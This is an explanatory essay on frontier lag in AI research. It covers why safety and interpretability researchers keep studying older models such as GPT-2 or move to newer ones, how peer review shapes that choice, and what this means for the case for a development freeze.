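# Why AI safety researchers move from older models to newer ones, and what that says about a development freeze

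## Older models, newer models and the case for a freeze

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. Much of the work involves running tests on a particular AI model and publishing the results. The models researchers choose change quickly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of thousands of published language model evaluations, notes that the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months, while a new academic paper takes about a year. A researcher who spends two years studying one model will probably finish after its developer has replaced it.

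Many researchers move to newer models as they come out. This matters for policy because some people who worry about AI want the world to temporarily stop training more capable models, so that safety research can catch up with the existing ones. If researchers leave a model because they have learned most of what they can from it, they would soon run short of useful work during a freeze, but they might not if they leave for other reasons.

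### A trained model as an object of study

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input text to predict what comes next. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text, compares the network's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights so that the next predictions are slightly better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, points out that developers design only this training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

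When training ends, the developer saves the weights, which stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. This makes a finished model convenient to study. Two teams with identical copies can feed in the same text and record the same internal activity, apart from small rounding differences. They can also switch off any component, observe the effect and restore it exactly. Biologists can temporarily silence chosen cells in a living mouse, but they have far less access to the whole brain and far less control over it.

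A *fixed target* is one trained model, with unchanging weights, that many researchers study over years. Biologists have long worked this way with the fruit fly and *E. coli*, but Sharkey and colleagues note that their own field has not agreed on an equivalent. Ideally, the model would be open, cheap to run and similar to a broad range of other systems. Other people could repeat its training on the same public data, and there would be several versions trained from different random starting points. Researchers have made heavy use of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, though it meets only some of these conditions. Studying the same model lets researchers check one another's results and build tools that work for everyone studying it. Sharkey and colleagues warn in the same review that a field may accumulate true findings about one network that have no practical use.

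A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so no model keeps the label for long. In early 2023, when researchers were submitting papers for the first issue of the medical journal *NEJM AI*, the frontier consisted of GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4. By May 2026, according to Gringras and Salahshoor, it consisted of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For their own measurements, they count only the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time, which excludes models that companies have trained but not released.

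Product names can obscure which model a study tested. "ChatGPT" has referred to many successive models, and companies sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their best ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The same model can also perform very differently with web search or a step-by-step reasoning mode turned on. Two teams may therefore both report a finding about "ChatGPT" after testing different models under different conditions.

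How much a researcher can do with a model depends on access. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model*, then inspect and alter them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, stress that nobody can recall such a model after its release. They mean this as a warning about misuse, but it also guarantees that scientists will still be able to study the model in ten years. Most leading commercial models run on the company's own computers, and outsiders can only send text and receive text back, through a service the company can switch off. Anthropic (2026), which retired its model Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* (2026), Anthropic normally ends public access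 to a retired model but keeps the weights. Opus 3 was an exception and stayed available to paying users.

Outside researchers who want to study a model's internals usually have to use an open-weight model that is somewhat behind the best closed ones. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at less than a year.

### Interpretability and alignment research

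*Interpretability* is the attempt to explain what happens inside a model between the input and the output. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that Sharkey and colleagues review, researchers consider a network understood when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on inputs they have never tried, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

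A common approach is reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In one standard test, a researcher gives the model the text "the capital of France is" and, partway through the computation, replaces one component's activity with its activity on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the text is about. The test can't detect information that the two sentences share, such as that the answer should be a city.

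A *circuit* is a set of components in a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Circuits are slow to find and even slower to check. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in their field have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several convincing explanations that later turned out to be false.

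*Alignment* research is about getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and about noticing when they do not. Researchers can do some of it without examining a model's internals, for example by putting the model in a tempting situation through the company's service and recording what it does. Other work combines alignment with interpretability, such as a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which the review describes. It showed that in chat-trained language models, a single direction in the space of internal activity is causally important for refusing harmful requests. An experiment like that needs access to the weights and a model that refuses requests, which nobody trained GPT-2 to do.

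### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Conferences in machine learning serve much the same purpose as journals in other sciences. An accepted paper at a leading conference counts heavily towards a doctorate or a job. Submissions to one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

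The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track describes the review process. Authors anonymously submit up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers, who are other researchers and often authors themselves, score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors which objections could decide the outcome. The authors may then reply and include new results, but they may not submit a revised paper. According to the handbook, reviewers who suggest new experiments should remember that authors may lack the computing power to run large ones in so short a time. After further discussion, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior organisers check the decision.

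NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a May 6 deadline for full papers and scheduled decisions for September 24, twenty weeks later. At the pace of releases that Gringras and Salahshoor describe, a frontier model studied in a May submission could easily have been superseded by the time reviewers replied.

### Three senses of "novelty"

Reviewers look for novelty, and researchers who move to a newer model often give it as their reason. Novelty can mean several things. A *new idea* is a method, concept or way of posing a problem that nobody had proposed before. A *new result* is a fact that nobody had established, and it may well come from an old method applied to an old model. A *new object of study* is a model that researchers have not yet examined, whatever the question and method.

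Suppose a student repeats the Paris and Rome experiment, unchanged, on a model that came out last month. The student is applying an old idea to a new model, and may or may not have a new result. Sharkey and colleagues note that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability work had covered just three families of models, one for images and two for text, and that nobody knew how far its findings held elsewhere. Repeating the experiment on quite a different kind of model could help to settle that, but repeating it on a close relative of GPT-2 probably would not. A second student who invents a better way of breaking GPT-2 into parts, and finds a circuit that everyone had missed, has both a new idea and a new result, even though the model dates from 2019.

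Researchers move from older models to newer ones because they prefer new objects of study, which the official reviewing criteria do not require. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, original work can bring new tasks, framings, metrics or methods, and fresh insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". The guidelines do not list using a newer model, though reviewers may apply different standards in practice.

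### The freeze and the argument against it

A *development freeze* is a period in which no one trains models more capable than those that already exist, while research on existing models continues. Public proposals vary in where they draw the line. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a 2023 debate whose participants had in mind a government ban on frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Here, the line is set by the most capable models that exist on the day the freeze begins.

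Supporters of a freeze hope that safety research could catch up with AI systems if researchers had a few years with the same ones. *We're not ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers can already learn a huge amount from the best models of the day. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, would halt progress until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful current AIs. One objection from critics is that alignment researchers need more advanced models to experiment on.

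One line of reasoning suggests that the hope is misplaced:

1. Discoveries about a given model slow down after a few years.
2. They slow down because little is left to learn about it.
3. A freeze would confine researchers to models like that.
4. So a freeze would soon stop paying.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth is hard to deny. The third needs qualifying, though. At the start of a freeze, researchers would still have the newest models, which hardly anyone would have studied, and it would take years for those to become well studied. "Soon" in the conclusion therefore means some years into the freeze, and how many depends on how fast researchers run out of new things to learn from a model.

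The second premise carries most of the weight, and a little arithmetic shows why it does not follow from the first. Call the skilled effort that people spend on a model *research attention*, and measure it in researcher-years. Call the number of new findings per researcher-year the *yield*. Then

discoveries per year = researcher-years spent per year × yield.

In an invented example, forty people work on a model for a year and each makes one finding every two years, so the year brings twenty discoveries. If thirty-six of them leave and the other four carry on at the same rate, the year brings two. Discoveries have fallen by nine tenths, even though the model is as rich in potential findings as before. The first premise is about the left-hand side of the equation and the second is about the yield, so a count of papers is not enough to infer one from the other.

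### Three explanations for a slowdown

The second premise is one explanation of a falling count, and it has two rivals.

*Exhausted knowledge* is the explanation that discoveries about a model fall because little is left to find with the available tools. For example, a team that spends a year tracing every step of a tiny network trained only to add numbers learns nothing new about it in the second year. New tools can make further discoveries possible in the same model. Early researchers tried to read networks one neuron at a time and found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Later researchers developed methods that split a network's activity into different and often cleaner pieces, and they could apply these methods to the same weights.

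*Abandoned attention* is the explanation that discoveries about an older model decline because fewer people are studying it. For example, a group of students might map half of a circuit in GPT-2, then switch to a newer model to improve their job prospects, and nobody maps the other half. In this case, the same effort would still produce as many discoveries, and the missing ones would have been worth having.

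*Lost relevance* is the explanation that researchers could still learn much about a model, but the findings would no longer be worth the effort. For example, they could write ten more papers about a mechanism found only in a design that every developer has dropped, and none would help with a system that people use. Researchers leave the model under both lost relevance and abandoned attention, so the number still working on it can't distinguish the two. The difference is whether useful findings are missed because they left.

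These explanations can all be true of one model. Researchers may have finished studying its arithmetic, abandoned their study of its grammar halfway through, and rightly lost interest in a quirk of its vocabulary. But the explanations have very different consequences for a freeze. If researchers have learned all they can from a model, the argument against a freeze still stands. If they left work unfinished, the argument's second premise is false, and a freeze would also take away the newer models that distracted them. If the findings stopped mattering, the consequence depends on why. If a more capable model made them irrelevant, a freeze would prevent this for as long as it lasted.

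## Which models researchers actually study

In the fields where people have counted, most recent papers are not about recent frontier models, so researchers there do not all move to each new frontier model as it comes out. A paper's *frontier lag* is the gap, measured in time or capability, between the model it studies and the best model available when its authors did the work.

### The lag in applied research

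Gringras and Salahshoor measured it in terms of capability, for papers that test language models on practical tasks. The September 2026 version of their audit starts from 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Papers qualified if they reported a numerical result for at least one named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law, programming or education. The researchers used a language model to select 18,574 papers based on their titles and abstracts, and coded a sample by hand to check its output.

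Gringras and Salahshoor compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining results from many standard tests into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model it tested and subtracted that model's score from the score of the best model publicly available at the time. This measure is lenient because a paper that tested one up-to-date model and several old ones counts as up to date.

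The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, a little less than the usual difference between successive generations of a model. It grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. About one paper in six had tested the best model available. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most common choice in every quarter from the start of 2024 until the autumn of 2025, when GPT-4o replaced it, although GPT-5 was already out.

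Vague reporting inflates the figure somewhat. For 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the strongest recorded model is GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them name such a model. Most of the others say only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead chose a version by date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

### What the missing dates do to the result

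A much larger uncertainty comes from the dates of the tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process state a test date. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was just 3.52 points.

The best available models keep improving, so assuming a later test date makes the tested model appear further behind. The table shows the median gap under three assumptions about when the tests took place, and for the papers with stated dates. The last column converts points into months, using Epoch AI's September 2026 report that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

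| When the tests took place | Median gap in points | Rough equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication (assumed) | 14.84 | 13 |
| 180 days earlier (assumed) | 10.45 | 9 |
| 365 days earlier (assumed) | 3.83 | 3 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 |

Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it is roughly the median time between submitting a paper and publishing it. That leaves no time for analysing the results and writing them up before submission, so the assumption probably dates many tests too late and overstates the gap. Assuming a year instead brings the median gap close to the figure for papers with known dates.

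Papers with stated dates may be unusual in other ways, though, so it would be premature to replace 10.45 with 3.52. In medicine 28% of papers give a date, against 5% in programming, and authors who record when they ran a test may also choose their models more carefully. Even among papers with stated dates, a quarter tested models at least 12.63 points behind. There is stronger evidence that the gap is widening, since it widens by at least 1.83 points a year under every assumption about dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

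The conversion into months is rough too. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period they cover. At that rate, the nine months would become ten. The best score also rises in jumps, so a model can fall several points behind in a day and then no further for months. Some of the gap is also unrelated to age. A researcher who tests GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o isn't using an older model, but the conversion counts the choice as a delay.

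The audit covers applied evaluation, not interpretability, and even there the median lag ranges from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. Gringras and Salahshoor also say they do not know why researchers chose the models they did.

### Where the delay arises

Journals cause some of the delay, but probably less than one would expect. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined the age of the newest model in each of 1,845 publications, many of them clinical. The median age at publication rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 papers for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model, 97% came out after the successor did.

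Gabashvili also had submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication followed a median of 137 days later. Even with instant peer review, most of these articles would have been about models that were many months old.

The 299 days between the model's release and the submission include the wait before the researchers took up the model, the experiments, the writing, and perhaps rejections from other journals. Gabashvili could not separate these. Complicated studies did not use noticeably older models than simple studies did, although they might be expected to take longer.

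Scientists tend to move on from older models, even though those models still appear in new papers. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through the papers that cite them, counting only papers that used the model to produce their results. Use of a model typically rises, peaks and declines. It peaked after about four years for models released in 2019, and after about eighteen months for those released in 2023. The time that use stays above half its peak shrank by 23% with each later year of release.

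Part of that trend could be an illusion, because Trišović leaves out models whose use is still rising, so any recent model in the analysis must have peaked early. But the trend weakened only modestly when Trišović restricted the analysis to models with a longer record. A bigger reservation is that these scientists mostly used language models as tools, for jobs such as sorting documents. Someone who uses a model that way has much more reason to switch when a better one arrives than someone halfway through working out how a particular model does arithmetic.

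### Interpretability and alignment

The closest thing to a count of the models that interpretability researchers study covers only one topic, what language models know about syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on it, published up to July 2025. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the roughly 3,000 results. GPT-2 and two close relatives of BERT, all from 2018 or 2019, bring the share to 62%.

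Those figures pool all the years, and many of the papers date from when BERT was fairly new. The number of papers on the topic peaked in 2022. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while later studies more often examined models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 and current chatbots do. So this literature has partly moved on from BERT, but the pooled figures don't show how far behind the frontier it now is.

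Recent work on circuits uses both old and fairly new models. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published snapshots from training. The replication study *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reuses the two models in the original work, GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model, and adds Llama 3.1 8B. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026) still uses GPT-2 Small for its language experiments. Some researchers therefore still work with older models, though four papers are too few to establish what is typical.

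Some researchers have moved to much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from circuits in small networks to sparse autoencoders, one of the newer methods for splitting up a network's activity. By mid-2024, researchers could apply these autoencoders to models with billions of parameters.

Benchmarks are also evidence, because their designers have to guess which models other people will want to use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed *MIB* to be a lasting standard for comparing interpretability methods. They chose four open-weight models that cover a range of sizes, families, abilities and prominence in the field. Three date from 2024, and the fourth is GPT-2 Small. The table shows how often each model answered the benchmark's tasks correctly.

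| Model | Indirect object | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The first task is indirect object identification. The model is given text in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small does this better than Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than sixty times its size, but it fails at all the other tasks. It scores far below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-choice science questions, presumably because it often doesn't answer with one of the four letters.

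Mueller and colleagues say that explaining how a model does a task generally makes sense only if the model does the task well. By that standard, GPT-2 Small is useful for one of their tasks. They add that it may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models. The best reason to include it in the benchmark is that so many people have already studied it.

The evidence for alignment research is thinner. Researchers who only need to send text to a model can start on a frontier model the day it becomes available, so their lag could be short, but none of the audits above counts them separately. For *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) built LLMEvalDB, a database of 18,127 results in 1,737 papers from 2023 and 2024, with safety as one of its categories. GPT-4 supplied 12,475 of the results and Claude 3 Opus 661. They deliberately collected results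 for only four closed models, so the database can't show how many researchers chose an older model or an open one.

### Why GPT-2 Small persists

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run and is small enough to search thoroughly. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* reports 32,491 connections between its components, compared with 1,592,881 in Llama 2. Testing every connection would take about 49 times as many tests on Llama 2, and each test would need more compute.

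If a model is small enough, researchers can sometimes find an exact answer instead of an estimate. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports that, at one of its thresholds, the smallest set of heads sufficient for indirect object identification has three heads. Establishing this required ruling out every smaller set, including all 10,296 pairs.

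*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already explained how GPT-2 Small does this task with a circuit of 26 heads, and the 2026 paper took most of its candidates from that circuit. Anyone who invents a new method for finding circuits can likewise try it on GPT-2 Small and compare the result with earlier work, which doesn't exist for a model that came out last month.

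A Stanford group also trained five near-copies of GPT-2, all the same size as the original and made by one recipe, but each from a different random starting point. Researchers can use them to check whether a circuit is an accident of one training run. *The price of knowing how a network computes* covers these networks as well. Sharkey and colleagues wanted an ideal fixed target to have, among other things, several versions from different starting points, and GPT-2 now comes close to having them.

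Software also makes it easier to keep studying older models. TransformerLens, a free library, lets researchers record and alter a model's internal activity without writing the code for this themselves. The 2025 replication study used it for GPT-2 Small and Pythia. The library also supports newer models, and the same study used it for Llama 3.1 8B. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which examined circuits in six models, thanks the community for the library. Once someone has adapted shared tools to a newer model, they make it easier for other researchers to switch.

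*Architecture, Not Scale* also casts some doubt on the idea that older models are easier to understand. It found that the design of a model's attention heads predicted the shape of its circuits better than the model's size did. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation to save resources. In the tested models with this design, circuits relied mostly on one or two heads. Circuits were more spread out in comparable models with the older design, which GPT-2 also has. This suggests that GPT-2 Small owes its popularity more to its size and history than to a clear internal layout, though it doesn't make a large modern model easier to study than GPT-2 Small.

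### The count that is missing

None of these sources shows how interpretability researchers divide their effort among models from year to year. A useful count would record the models studied in every interpretability paper from a given year and distinguish the main objects of study from models included only for comparison. It should also include work outside journals and conferences, since much interpretability research never goes through peer review.

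The count would then need correcting for the growth of the field. Suppose that GPT-2 Small featured in 40 of 100 papers in one year and in 60 of 400 four years later. Its share would have fallen from 40% to 15% as researchers increasingly preferred other models, but the number of papers featuring it would have risen by half. A falling share therefore doesn't show that researchers have abandoned a model. The model may still be getting more attention than ever, and discoveries depend on the total amount of attention.

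Papers are also a poor unit of effort. One may take five people a year of work on a single circuit, while another includes GPT-2 Small because a student added it to a table in an afternoon. Estimating research attention in researcher-years would require knowing how many authors each paper had, how long they worked, and how they split their time between models. Changes in method also affect the counts. One common way to study BERT-like models is to train a simple classifier to read grammatical information out of the network. Graichen and colleagues found that the number of papers doing this fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They link the drop to an influential criticism of the method, but a count by model alone would make it look like a loss of interest in BERT.

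Most of this data would be cheap to collect. Park and colleagues used a language model to search more than 300,000 papers and extract the results they wanted, which took one day and cost under $500. They checked 40 records by hand, and all 40 had the correct model name. Estimating the effort behind each paper would be harder and might require asking its authors.

### How researchers can move to newer models and still fall behind

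Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of applied papers shows that researchers can move to newer models while falling further behind the best ones. Over the period it covers, the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, and the gap between them and the models in published papers widened by about 4 points a year. The models in the papers must therefore have improved by roughly 8 points a year, about two thirds as fast as the best models.

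Publication delay alone can produce this pattern. A team may pick the best model available and still publish a paper about an old one. If companies release models faster while research takes just as long, the models in each new paper will be further out of date. Reviewers could reduce the lag by asking for a newer model after submission, but Gabashvili's data show little sign of this. Only 11 of 556 articles included a model released after the journal received the manuscript, and some of those may be date errors.

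Cost and access add to the lag. A research group may want the best model but be able to afford only the smaller version. Gringras and Salahshoor consider this plausible, though they did not measure it. Interpretability researchers outside the companies are more constrained because they usually have to use open-weight models, so they start behind however keen they are on new models. A fair measure of their choices would compare the model they studied with the best open-weight model available to them.

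Tools and earlier findings also keep researchers working on some older models more than others. GPT-2 Small has years of results, replicas and software behind it, while the latest open-weight model has the appeal of being new. An ordinary open-weight model from two or three years ago may have neither advantage. If researchers are abandoning models that are still useful to study, these are the most likely candidates, and the fame of GPT-2 Small would make the problem easy to miss.

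## What reviewers and publication venues reward

Peer review is one reason researchers might neglect a model that is still worth studying. Reviewers can have this effect without rejecting papers about older models, if authors expect trouble and choose a newer model next time.

### How a review can change the choice of model

Interpretability researchers choose a model early because they then build tools for it and work out what its parts do, and much of that work doesn't carry over to another model. Months later, perhaps during peer review, a developer releases a successor, and a reviewer asks whether the result holds for the new model too. The authors have to run more experiments or explain why they won't, and they will probably remember this when they plan their next project.

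Authors don't have long to respond to reviews. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, set a deadline of September 16, 2026, for submissions to its 2027 meeting and planned to release the reviews on October 29. Authors would then have ten working days, until November 11, to revise their papers, with an extra page for new results and discussion. Reviewers could ignore any revision that differed greatly from the original.

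Suppose two researchers have spent eight months finding a circuit in an open-weight model from 2024. (The figures here are invented.) The developer releases a successor in October, and a reviewer asks them to repeat the work on it. Repeating everything would take 60 person-days, and they have 20 between them, so they settle for adapting their software and rerunning only the main experiment. This takes 12 person-days and $500 of computing, which leaves 8 person-days for every other objection in the reviews.

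The conference accepts the paper. For their next project, the researchers can keep the old model or spend 15 person-days moving their tools to the newest one. They guess that the chance of another such request is 60% if they stay and 20% if they move, since another model may come out. Each request takes 12 person-days of extra experiments, so they can expect to spend about 7 person-days on requests if they stay and about 2 if they move. Moving would take 15 person-days and save only about 5, so it isn't worth it.

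Fear of rejection could change the result. If a rejection adds 50 person-days of rewriting and delay, researchers will expect moving to a newer model to save time once they believe the older one raises the risk of rejection by more than 20 percentage points. They may be wrong, but they are unlikely to find out, because they will have stopped submitting papers about older models. On these numbers, researchers' beliefs about reviewers affect the decision more than the work reviewers actually ask for.

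A rejection also means that the model will be older by the time the paper is reviewed again. ICLR scheduled its decisions for December 9. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, had a deadline of January 28 in 2026 and announced its decisions on April 30. If it keeps a similar calendar in 2027, authors who submit there after a rejection from ICLR will get a second decision more than seven months after they first submitted. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look up earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, so they may ask for a newer model even if the authors have already added one.

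### What the venues ask for

None of the large venues lists model age as a reviewing criterion. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service shared by the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, comes closest to telling reviewers to ignore it. Its guidelines list common reviewer comments that are not always real weaknesses. Authors can report reviews that rely on some of these comments.

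Item H14 on the list is the demand that authors compare their results with a closed model. ACL Rolling Review considers this demand reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim. Outsiders know little about closed models, including whether the test questions were in their training data, so the comparison may mean nothing. The guidelines attribute many such demands to an unstated assumption that scientific questions "can only be asked of the 'best' models". Many important questions, including nearly all those about a model's internal mechanisms, require more openness than those models offer.

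H14 doesn't help an author who studied GPT-2 and is asked to add Llama 3.1, because anyone can download Llama's weights. H13, on extra experiments, is more relevant. Reviewers can always think of another experiment, but a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claim. Reviewers should suggest any further experiments, not reject the paper for lacking them. ACL Rolling Review also tells reviewers that a paper doesn't need record-breaking results, and that they should give reproductions and analyses of earlier work fair consideration.

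Other parts of the guidelines give reviewers grounds to ask about the choice of model. Under M4, authors should explain why they chose their models and relate the choice to their claims, but reviewers who would have chosen other models should accept the choice if the sample is appropriate. Under R2, reviewers should object when authors draw conclusions about language models in general from models of a certain size.

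The scoring system also lets reviewers favor newer models. Since February 2025, reviewers have given separate scores for soundness, excitement and the overall assessment. They must justify a low soundness score in the review, but the excitement score reflects personal taste and needs no justification. A reviewer who is tired of reading about GPT-2 should not lower a careful GPT-2 paper's soundness score for that reason, but may lower its excitement score. The overall score reflects both, along with novelty and likely impact. The guidelines still encourage reviewers to consider recommending papers that don't excite them.

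ICML and NeurIPS make a similar distinction. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, and counts new insight from evaluating existing methods as originality. But both conferences also score significance, which includes whether others are likely to use or build on the work. A reviewer could sincerely conclude that few people will build on a study of an old model.

Some venues officially acknowledge that reviewers' tastes distort the results of review. ACL Rolling Review says under H4 that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish, and that reviewers may be unnecessarily conservative. NeurIPS tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment, which benefits more mainstream work. Neither gives figures. If both are right, the safe choice for a researcher is to apply a familiar method to a new model, because the paper then has a new object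 of study without requiring anyone to accept a new idea.

### Recent papers and recent models

Venues do protect authors from some requests for comparisons with newer work. ACL treats a paper as contemporaneous if it appeared less than three months before the submission deadline. Authors should still cite and discuss such a paper as far as they can, but they don't have to make a detailed comparison that would need new experiments or in-depth analysis. When authors resubmit, ACL Rolling Review still counts the three months back from the original deadline, so the list of required comparisons doesn't grow with each round.

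The other conferences have similar rules with a shorter period. The entry for ICLR comes from its 2026 reviewer guide.

| Venue | Which papers count as contemporaneous | How the venue treats preprints |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | Those that appeared less than three months before the deadline | Same cut-off as for published papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Those online after March 1, about two months before the deadline | Same cut-off as for published papers |
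| ICML 2026 | Those made public less than two months before the deadline | Depends on the custom of the subfield |
| ICLR 2026 | Those published in the two months before the deadline | Authors need not compare with work available only as a preprint |

NeurIPS gives authors less relief than the table suggests, because it still expects experimental comparisons with contemporaneous work where they are feasible.

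These rules cover only papers, so they don't stop a reviewer from asking for results on a model released the week before the deadline. A venue could easily add a sentence to cover new models, but a three-month window might be too short. In Gabashvili's journal articles, the newest model was typically about ten months old at submission, so a successor could already have been out for half a year.

When a request arrives after the deadline, authors have to rely on the general rules about extra experiments. ICLR allows reviewers to ask for them if they are limited in scope and validate results already in the paper. Running the main test on one more model could meet that condition, but finding a new circuit probably wouldn't. NeurIPS asks area chairs to tell authors which requested experiments are unreasonable, so that they don't waste the response period on them. This could help a great deal,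 but only if the area chair agrees that the request is unreasonable.

### What reviewers write

ACL Rolling Review compiled its list from problems at past conferences, so the organisers had presumably seen complaints like H13 and H14 more than once. However, the list doesn't include frequencies, so it can't show how common such complaints are.

A reviewer with several papers to review might ask for results on a newer model because the request is easy to make. According to ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference, an average of more than four each. Asking "does this hold for a newer model?" takes one sentence and doesn't require a close reading of the paper, though the authors may need two weeks to answer.

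The best available evidence on what reviewers ask for is *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), which used a language model to break nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews into separate criticisms and sort them by type. Requests about the scope of the experiments rose from 13% of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 18% in 2027, while complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%. Reviews contained a little over seven criticisms each throughout, so the number of scope requests per review also rose, from about 1 to about 1.3.

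Many of those requests have nothing to do with newer models, because a reviewer who wants another dataset or task is also asking about scope. Conversely, a request for a newer model could end up under comparisons, generalization or scalability, which are separate categories in Gusev's scheme. One example in Gusev's instructions to the language model is a complaint that authors tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is about size, not age. The reviews also come from different stages of the review process. Those from 2020–2022 are final versions, while those from 2027 date from the discussion period, when reviewers could still change them.

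Gusev's main finding is that reviewers of the same paper increasingly make the same criticisms. The average overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. This could make requests for experiments harder to resist, since an area chair is more likely to side with two reviewers than with one. The overlap was greater between reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model. The detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews, but this doesn't measure how many were machine-written, because it also flags many reviews that people wrote and then had a language model polish.

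Requests for new experiments are more common in reviews written by language models than in human reviews. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used three models to review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, and compared the results with human reviews. Human reviewers recommended a specific action for 69% of the weaknesses they raised, and 21% of those recommendations were for a new experiment. The model-written reviews included a recommendation for nearly every weakness, and 30% or 31% of those were for new experiments. About one weakness in seven therefore led to a request for a new experiment in the human reviews, compared with about three in ten in the model-written reviews.

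Fichtl and colleagues also searched the ICLR reviews for stock phrases that would fit almost any paper, including calls for "comparison with more recent work". Llama 4 Scout used them most, with each phrase appearing in between 9 and 37 of its 50 reviews. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. Fichtl and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the call for recent work, and "work" could mean papers or methods as easily as models. GPT-5 used each phrase in at most 8 reviews, so the phrases may disappear as reviewers adopt better models. Requests for experiments may continue, because GPT-5 recommended experiments as often as the other two models did.

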